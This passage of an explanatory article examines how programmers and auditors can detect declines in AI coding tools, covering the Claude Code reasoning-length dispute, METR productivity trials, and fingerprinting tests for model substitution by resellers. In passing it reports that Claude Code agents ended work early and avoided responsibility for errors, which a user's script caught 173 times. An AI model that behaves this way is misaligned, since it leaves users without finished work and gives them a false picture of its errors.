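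For a fall from 80% to 75%, the terms in brackets add up to 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475. Dividing by 0.05² and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 1,090 tasks. The table gives other cases for someone who does 50 tasks a week.

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Tasks needed before, and again after | Weeks needed before, and again after |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 2,940 | 59 |
| 75% | 1,090 | 22 |
| 70% | 290 | 6 |
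| 60% | 80 | Under 2 |

One week of work on each side of the change is too little to detect the fall in the 75% case. With 50 tasks before the change and 50 after, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 8.3 percentage points, which is larger than the five-point fall. The programmer would have only about a 9% chance of getting a statistically significant result, and about a 24% chance of seeing a higher success rate in the week after the decline than in the week before. Collecting 22 weeks of data on each side wouldn't help much, because the toolmaker would probably change the tool many times in that period.

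If the success rate fell to 60%, the same two weeks would give a convincing result about 61% of the time. So it is reasonable to take a heavy user's report of a severe drop seriously, even without a formal test.

The formula underestimates how many tasks are needed because it treats every task as independent. A week's tasks often involve the same part of a project, so one awkward file can cause several failures. If tasks come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the number needed rises from 1,090 to about 2,070.

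However, a user who can't detect a change in the success rate might still notice that the model has started working differently, because users see more than whether a task succeeded. When Anthropic's servers put Thai characters into English answers in 2025, one example was enough to show that something was wrong. Logs can also contain thousands of small actions for each finished task.

### The logs behind GitHub issue 42796

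Users made a detailed attempt of this kind in early April 2026. Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796, "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", in Claude Code's public GitHub repository. The logs behind the report belonged to an engineer, Ben Vanik. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a programmer's account of the episode, credits him with the data analysis. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Vanik, posting as benvanik (2026), explains that Claude produced the report from his data.

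The analysis covers 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, from January 30 to April 1, 2026. InfoQ (2026) called it an independent audit. It was independent of Anthropic, but it came from customers already unhappy with the tool, and all the logs came from one engineer's work on four projects.

Its best-known claim is that Claude's reasoning had become 67% shorter by late February. Claude Code had stopped saving readable reasoning by mid-March, so Vanik needed another way to estimate its length. Each block of reasoning in the logs comes with a signature, a long string of characters. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, explains that the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form and that the readable text is only a summary. The estimate worked like this:

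1. In 7,146 blocks, the log had both a signature and readable text. Their lengths rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.971.
2. The signature was about 2.65 times as long as the text. Vanik could therefore estimate the length of the reasoning in the other 10,725 blocks from their signatures.
3. He compared the median block in different periods. It fell from about 2,200 characters between January 30 and February 8 to about 720 in late February, and to about 600 after March 12.

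The logs also showed changes in how Claude worked, and these didn't depend on the signatures. The last row of this table is calculated from the report's percentages.

| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
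| Approximate number of edits | 1,160 | 14,400 | 14,900 |

### Anthropic's reply

According to the report, reduced reasoning caused the decline, and users could not see the reduction because the reasoning was hidden. In his reply, bcherny called the hiding "a UI-only change". He attributed the shorter reasoning to adaptive thinking, which became the default on February 9, and to the lower effort default in early March. He then closed the issue.

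The effort change came too late to explain a drop in late February, but the timing of adaptive thinking fits. Cherny's warning about hidden reasoning in saved logs doesn't apply to February, because by Vanik's count all the reasoning was readable until March 4.

Vanik answered that he had set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off, and had still seen far less reasoning for a month. He didn't say when he had changed those settings. If he had used them throughout, neither of Cherny's explanations would account for the drop in reasoning, but if he had changed them only after the trouble began, adaptive thinking could still explain what he saw in February.

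bcherny later found turns with no reasoning in another user's transcripts and suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One person reported that this made a huge difference, but the user who supplied the transcripts kept getting poor results. *Thinking Depth Regression* mentions someone else who saw no invented details for 20 hours after making the change. These users were doing different work, so we can't tell from their reports whether the workaround helped.

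### Which findings hold up

Claude's reasoning probably got shorter in February, but the 67% figure is uncertain. The first period began before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison is partly between two models. The figure also measures the median length of a reasoning block rather than total reasoning per task. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, turning adaptive thinking off on Opus 4.6 also stops the model from reasoning between tool calls. If adaptive thinking made the model reason more between tool calls, the model could have done the same total reasoning in more, shorter blocks.

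The drop in reading is firmer evidence, because anyone with the logs could count the files again. But the early figures rest on less than a tenth as many edits as the later ones, and Vanik went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. The extra sessions can't explain the whole drop, because the ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16. So Claude did start reading less before it edited in these sessions, but the logs don't show how much of the change was due to a new model, adaptive thinking or different tasks.

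Some of the other claims are much weaker. Vanik wrote a script to stop Claude from ending work early or avoiding responsibility for errors. According to the report, it was triggered 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But he wrote it in response to that behavior, adding each phrase it checks for after a particular incident, so the count before March 8 is probably zero only because the script did not exist yet.

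The report also says that Claude Code sent 80 times as many requests in March as in February for about the same number of user prompts, and it attributes part of the increase to running more sessions. The February count of 1,498 requests looks incomplete, because the report's percentages imply more than 16,000 tool calls between January 30 and February 12, which would be over ten for every recorded request.

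Vanik also tested many users' suspicion that Claude reasoned less when Anthropic's servers were busy. In the later period, reasoning was 17.7% shorter outside US working hours, the opposite of what those users expected. The report still concluded that reasoning depended on server load, because the gap between the hours with the longest and shortest reasoning had grown from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold. But the hour with the longest reasoning, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks of it. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the gap is 2.6-fold again.

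The report also estimates that reasoning was down 75% in the first days of March. Yet it calls this period "pre-regression" and describes Vanik as then "emboldened" by February's success. He may not have noticed the change for weeks, or shorter reasoning may have done little harm until he gave Claude more to do.

Some changes are much easier to establish from logs. *Thinking Depth Regression* reports that Sean Swanson examined 119,866 requests and found that Claude Code began switching on March 6 from mostly keeping processed input for an hour to mostly keeping it for five minutes. Anthropic staff confirmed that the change was deliberate. It affected usage limits more than quality, and Swanson could read the setting directly from the logs instead of inferring it from the model's behavior.

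### What METR's trial says about self-assessment

Programmers can also misjudge how much an AI tool is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

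Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers misjudged the overall effect even though they had recorded their own times on each task.

The trial doesn't show that complaints about a decline are usually wrong. Its participants were too optimistic about AI, and people who complain may err in the other direction. It also compared work with and without AI rather than work with better and worse models. Someone who always overestimates a tool by the same amount could still be right about whether it has improved or declined. A direct test would secretly lower the effort setting for half of a group of programmers and ask all of them whether anything had changed. No published trial appears to have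 done this with coding models.

The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of what AI tools do for programmers. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant thought that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake. The participant had also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI.

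This problem was worse in METR's next experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for developers from the first trial (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on working time in either group. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR considers the results very weak evidence of the size of the benefit, and thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

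The developers may still have had some sense of where AI would help, even if they were poor judges of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

People's estimates have since become much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could find public work from two of them, and was confident that both were overstating the gain.

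## Can outside tests show which model is answering and how much work it did?

Outside tests can usually tell when a service answers every request with a different model from the one it names, often for a few cents. They are much less reliable when the substitute is a quantized copy of the right model or handles only some of the requests. Passing a test is also little evidence of how much work the model did. Closed models are harder to test than open ones because only the developer can supply a genuine copy for comparison.

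### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so two honest services running the same model will answer the same question differently. When Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness and tested 100 prompts, the answers from API services still never exactly matched those from local copies of the same models, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

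An auditor therefore collects many answers from the service and many from a reference, a copy of the named model that the auditor trusts. A statistical test gives the probability that the two sets of answers would differ at least this much if both came from the same model. If that probability is below a chosen limit, usually 5%, the auditor flags the service. The detection rate is the share of audits that flag the service when its model differs from the reference.

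A flag shows only that the answers differ, which can also happen when the right model runs with an added system prompt or different settings.

### Fingerprinting with chosen questions

Models have odd habits when they have to choose at random. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, asked Gemma-3-27B for a random digit at the start of a conversation, and it answered 3 in 94% of cases. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test on such habits:

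1. The auditor writes five questions with a short list of possible answers, such as letters, numbers or colors.
2. The auditor asks a trusted service each question 1,000 times and records how often each answer comes up. These frequencies are the model's fingerprint.
3. The auditor asks the suspect service each question 50 times, which makes 250 requests.
4. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of frequencies for each question.
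5. A formula combines the five results into one probability and gives the most weight to the questions that separate the services best.

The auditor needs only text from both services, so the test works on closed models. Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models for each of the others, for 240 pairs in all. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of those four cost less than five cents, after a one-time charge of up to 96 cents for the fingerprint.

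None of the 240 pairs involved a quantized copy of the named model, so these results don't show whether the test would catch one. Cai and colleagues tried a related method, training classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals by the style of their answers. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

The test can also flag the right model when only the prompt has changed. When Miao and colleagues told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase, the test flagged it in at least 99% of audits. It flagged GPT-6 Sol every time they added a long, neutral passage of context. A coding tool adds thousands of words of instructions, so an auditor who tests a model through one should collect the reference answers through the same tool.

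A dishonest reseller could also detect test questions and send them to the real model. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of test questions of several common kinds and mistook 1% of real user requests for tests.

### Fingerprinting a coding agent by its actions

A coding agent's actions can also help identify the model behind it. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIDAR, a method that gives the agent three small programming jobs, each in two versions. In the first job, the agent fixes a function that mishandles blank text, with or without an instruction to run the tests. In the second, the first test run either works normally or fails with a temporary error. In the third, an existing test either agrees with the user's specification or contradicts it.

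LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements, including whether the agent checked its work after its final edit. In one example of the blank-text job, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file before replying, and MiniMax M3 ran the unit tests.

The researchers tested 24 models, including closed ones, in three harnesses and collected 90 reference runs for each model in each harness. LIDAR named the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. When the agent might be running a model with no reference runs, LIDAR correctly identified 71% to 76% of the known models and mistook 12% to 15% of the unknown ones for known models.

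These tests are closer to everyday coding than questions about random digits, but the researchers assumed that a single model did all the work. They did not test sessions that switch between models, as would happen in a silent fallback, or models trained to imitate another model's habits.

### Comparing whole answers

Another approach is to compare ordinary text without looking for any particular habit. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

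MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here *x* and *x′* are answers from the reference *P*, and *y* and *y′* are answers from the service *Q*, all to the same prompt. E is the average, and *k* measures how similar two answers are. For *k*, Gao and colleagues counted the positions where two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down" match at three positions out of four. When both services run the same model, answers are as similar between the services as within each one, so the result is close to zero.

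In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected 250 answers from each side, an average of ten per prompt. An auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the discrepancy each time. The auditor flags the service if the real grouping gives a larger discrepancy than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (altered to leave a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It caught every swap between different models except for some within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services selling Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1.

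Later studies found more weaknesses. When Cai and colleagues tried the test on 8-bit copies of smaller models, its detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone. The test can also flag a service over a trivial difference. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that it flagged one Mistral service every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, it flagged the service 21% of the time.

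A provider's own system prompt can cause false alarms too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, tried to avoid them by applying MMD to a model's choice of tools instead of its wording. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. With 1,000 requests to each model, the method told apart all 630 pairs of open models. When the researchers added system prompts to the right model, AgentProv wrongly flagged it 7% of the time, compared with 67% for the text-based test.

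### Why a partial swap is harder to detect

Suppose a service sends a fraction *q* of requests to another model, *A*, and the rest to the right one. MMD² is the squared distance between the average features of the two sets of answers. Writing μ for those averages, the service's average is:

μ_Q = (1 − q)μ_P + qμ_A

The difference from the reference is therefore q(μ_A − μ_P), and squaring it gives:

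MMD²(P, Q) = q² · MMD²(P, A)

If the service substitutes another model for 10% of answers, the squared discrepancy is 1% of what it would be if the service had replaced the model completely. The chance variation in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 100 times as many. If 250 answers from each side were enough to detect a complete replacement, detecting a 10% substitution would take about 25,000 from each side.

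Cai and colleagues measured the same weakness by mixing answers from an 8-bit copy of a model with answers from the original. Once the copy's share fell to 20%, the test detected the quantization only about as often as chance.

Fingerprinting can estimate the share of requests that go to a substitute model. In simulations by Miao and colleagues in which half the requests went to a substitute, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 answers to each question and three points with 200. But they assumed that the service chose at random which requests to send to the substitute. If a service used a substitute only on long coding jobs, a test with short questions would find a share of zero.

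### The rank-based test

Zhu and colleagues wanted a test that a provider could not easily recognise. It uses ordinary prompts and sends each one to the service only once:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to the service and gets one answer.
2. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model.
3. The local copy gives every answer a score. For each token, it works out where that token stood in its own list of likely next tokens, and the score is the average of the logarithms of those positions.
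4. The auditor finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones.
5. After 100 prompts, the auditor checks whether the ranks are spread evenly.

If the service runs the right model, each answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of the 100 answers should land in the lowest tenth. A count of 30 would be strong evidence of a difference. The test needs only 100 requests to the service, but it also needs 10,000 local answers and access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

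Zhu and colleagues compared this test with MMD on quantized copies of three small models. They varied the share of requests sent to the quantized copy from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rates.

| Quantized copy | Rank test, chat prompts | MMD, chat prompts | Rank test, coding prompts | MMD, coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 39% | 21% | 14% | 17% |
| Llama, 4-bit | 64% | 63% | 59% | 35% |
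| Mistral, 4-bit | 59% | 50% | 46% | 33% |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama, 8-bit | 13% | 16% | 9% | 14% |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 5% | 9% | 4% | 6% |

Neither test detects 8-bit copies well, and both generally did worse on coding prompts than on chat. In the AgentProv experiments, added system prompts also made the rank test wrongly flag the correct model 53% of the time.

### Comparing token probabilities

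Token probabilities contain more information than the text alone. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, and an auditor can run the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compare the numbers. If the service reports 0.71 for a token and the copy gives 0.70, a difference in hardware could be the reason, but it would be hard to explain 0.40 from the copy that way. Each answer provides many comparisons, so the auditor may need only a few requests.

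Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest test that relies on software alone, and they think it can reveal quantization. But they published no detection rate for it, and they found that the probabilities vary somewhat between chips and software even when the model is the same. The auditor also needs the model's weights and a service that reports probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely candidates for each token, while Anthropic returned none. A dishonest service could stop reporting probabilities, or report real ones only when it suspects an audit.

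Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found a way to manage without the service's own numbers. They take the text it returns and use a local copy of the model to measure how surprising each answer is:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token, *s* is the surprisal (minus the logarithm of the token's probability), *H* is the model's expected surprisal at that point, and σ² is the variance. An answer with *z* above 3 is very unusual for the model. Honest services use different settings for randomness. The auditor therefore adjusts the local copy until the batch as a whole looks typical, then counts the individual answers that still stand out.

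This method avoids much of the difficulty with partial swaps because it is based on odd answers instead of a shift in the average. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the substitute writes about 20 of the answers. The auditor flags the service if the number of answers that stand out exceeds a threshold, which ranges from five to eight depending on the model and the type of request. The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, with a median of 99%. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest services. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the MMD and rank tests to allow for the same range of honest settings, neither test detected any 10% swaps in the cases they compared.

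The method still misses some substitutions. On long answers, it almost never detected when one deployment of Qwen3.6-27B replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. Services running 4-bit copies nearly always passed on short answers, partly because the researchers had counted some lower-precision copies as honest versions.

### Looking for a limit that affects 0.03% of requests

The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, by Anthropic's estimate, affected about 0.03% of traffic. The chance that *n* random requests include at least one limited request is:

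1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, *n* has to be ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997), or about 10,000. Even then, the auditor would probably have only a few weakened answers among thousands of normal ones, with nothing to mark them. A test that compares averages would have no realistic chance of detecting them. By the squared rule, MMD would need about 11 million times as many answers as it needs to detect a complete swap.

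The figure of 10,000 also assumes that the auditor samples from all of Anthropic's traffic. Because the limit depended on the subject of the request, an auditor who instead uses a fixed set of test tasks can run them every day for a year without triggering the limit if none of them involves building frontier models.

An auditor who knows which subject is restricted can do much better by sending only requests about it. However, the public had no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 to compare the answers with.

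### Closed models and long conversations

For an open model, an auditor can download the weights and run a reference copy. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so they can't use the rank test, the token comparison or API-TAIL. They can still use tests that need only text to check a reseller against the developer's official API, but that API can't serve as a trusted reference if the developer is under suspicion.

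Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones. This can show that something has changed since the first sample, but not that the first sample came from the right model. A programmer could also record the full request that a coding tool sends, submit it through the same company's API with the same settings, and compare the answers. A difference would show that the company treats the two products differently, but if the answers matched, the programmer would learn only that the two products are consistent with each other.

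Long conversations also make substitution harder to detect, even when the auditor has a trusted reference. Tian studied a reseller that uses the real model for the first four turns and a cheaper one for the next four. Because each request includes the whole history, the later turns contain 79% of the input tokens, and the switch cuts the reseller's bill by 52% to 61%. The substitute also copies the style of the earlier answers. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54%.

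The conversation also changes how the real model answers. When asked for a random digit, Gemma's most common answer changed from 3 to 7 in long conversations, where it gave 7 in 77% of cases. An auditor who used new conversations as the reference would have wrongly flagged Gemma every time and a genuine Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of sessions.

Tian's solution is to send the same history to the official API several times and see whether the reseller's answer stands out from the official ones. An honest reseller's answer is as likely as any other to rank last. With four official answers, that happens by chance one time in five, so the auditor has to combine results from several turns. After four turns and 16 calls to the official API, which cost about 45 cents for Sonnet, the method caught 81% of the substitutions and flagged 5.6% of the honest sessions. It should suit coding agents, which build up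 long histories, but Tian tested it on chat conversations rather than agents.

### The right model can still do less work

Most of these tests are designed to exclude effort. Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise used the lowest setting. Tian's method assumes that the service and the reference use the same effort. A service could therefore run the right model at half the promised effort and still pass a test made up of short questions. This may have happened with the resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the right model's fingerprint but scored far below it on medical questions.

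Testing the model's identity through the API would probably also not have detected Claude Code's decline in the spring of 2026, because Anthropic had changed neither the weights nor the API.

To test effort, an auditor would have to run harder tasks on a trusted service at each effort level and record the reasoning tokens, the files read, the checks run after the last edit and the success rate. The auditor could then compare the suspect service with each level to find the closest match. LIDAR already records some of these actions, but the researchers kept each model's settings fixed, so it isn't known whether LIDAR would misidentify a model on low effort as a different model.

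### What would make checking easier

Developers could make some of this detective work unnecessary, and users can do some checking of their own. Each measure proves something different.

| Measure | What it can prove | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and effort value in each response | What the service says it ran | The developer and any reseller |
| Fixed model version | That the developer has promised to keep the same model | The developer |
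| Private test tasks, repeated | That results have changed in the user's own setup | Nobody, if the provider can't recognise the tasks |
| Independent quality tracker | That results have changed for the tracker's account | The organisation running it |
| Audit of billed reasoning tokens | That the model wrote the tokens on the bill | The auditor |
| Secure hardware | Which software and weights ran | The chip maker, and whoever publishes the expected values |

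Model names in responses are easy to provide, and one has already revealed that OpenAI was rerouting Codex requests. They work well for detecting faults and fallbacks that a company is willing to admit, but a dishonest reseller can forge them, as Tian points out. Reporting an effort level would help most if it were the level the server applied rather than the level the user requested. Even an accurate level would not show how much the model reasoned on a particular turn.

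Requesting a fixed version of a model prevents an unexpected switch when the developer moves a general name to a new model. The safety classifiers, the serving software and the harness can still change. Users of open models can go further by hosting the weights themselves and checking that the file has not changed.

Private test tasks are the most direct way for programmers to find out whether a tool has become worse for them, and they can help locate the cause. If the current version of a harness does worse than an old one with the same model and effort setting, the harness is probably the cause. If both have declined equally, the cause is more likely to be on the provider's side. But small declines take many tasks to confirm, and a dishonest provider could learn to recognise repeated prompts, so it helps to vary the names and details.

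An independent tracker can run more tests than a single user can. At 100 tasks a day, it would need 11 days of results on each side of a change to detect a five-point fall in the success rate, instead of the 22 weeks a single user would need. But its account may not get the same treatment as everyone else's, because companies introduce changes gradually and some faults affect only some users. Its tasks also have to resemble real use. A tracker that never left a session idle for an hour would have missed the Claude Code reasoning bug.

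The usual benchmarks can also miss quantization. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge benchmark in its original form and 77.8% when quantized to 8 bits. A user who gets the 8-bit version may lose little on that kind of question, but may still be paying for the more expensive original.

Customers can't check the number of hidden reasoning tokens on their bill, so a provider that charges by the token could inflate it. The provider could also hide a cut in effort by reporting the old number of tokens after the model had started writing fewer. To make an audit possible, the provider could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the hidden text, with every response. An auditor could later request a random sample of the texts, check them against the hashes and count the tokens. This would show that the text existed when the provider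 sent the response, but not that the reasoning was useful, since the provider could pad it. The auditor would also need another way to confirm which model wrote the text.

Secure hardware comes closest to proving which model ran. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in an isolated area that the provider's other software can't alter. Before the model starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software and weights in that area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with a published value. If a provider loaded a quantized copy or a smaller model, the hash wouldn't match.

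The slowdown from the protection appears manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protected model produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, about 3% fewer, and the first token took 79 milliseconds instead of 68. They did not test a frontier model spread across many chips, where the slowdown could be different.

Providers have to choose to offer this. For closed models, the hash can show that the same file ran today as yesterday, but the user has to take the developer's word that the file is Claude Opus 5.5. The guarantee also covers only what is inside the isolated area, so the hash would still match if a provider added an instruction to the prompt or lowered the effort setting before the request got there.
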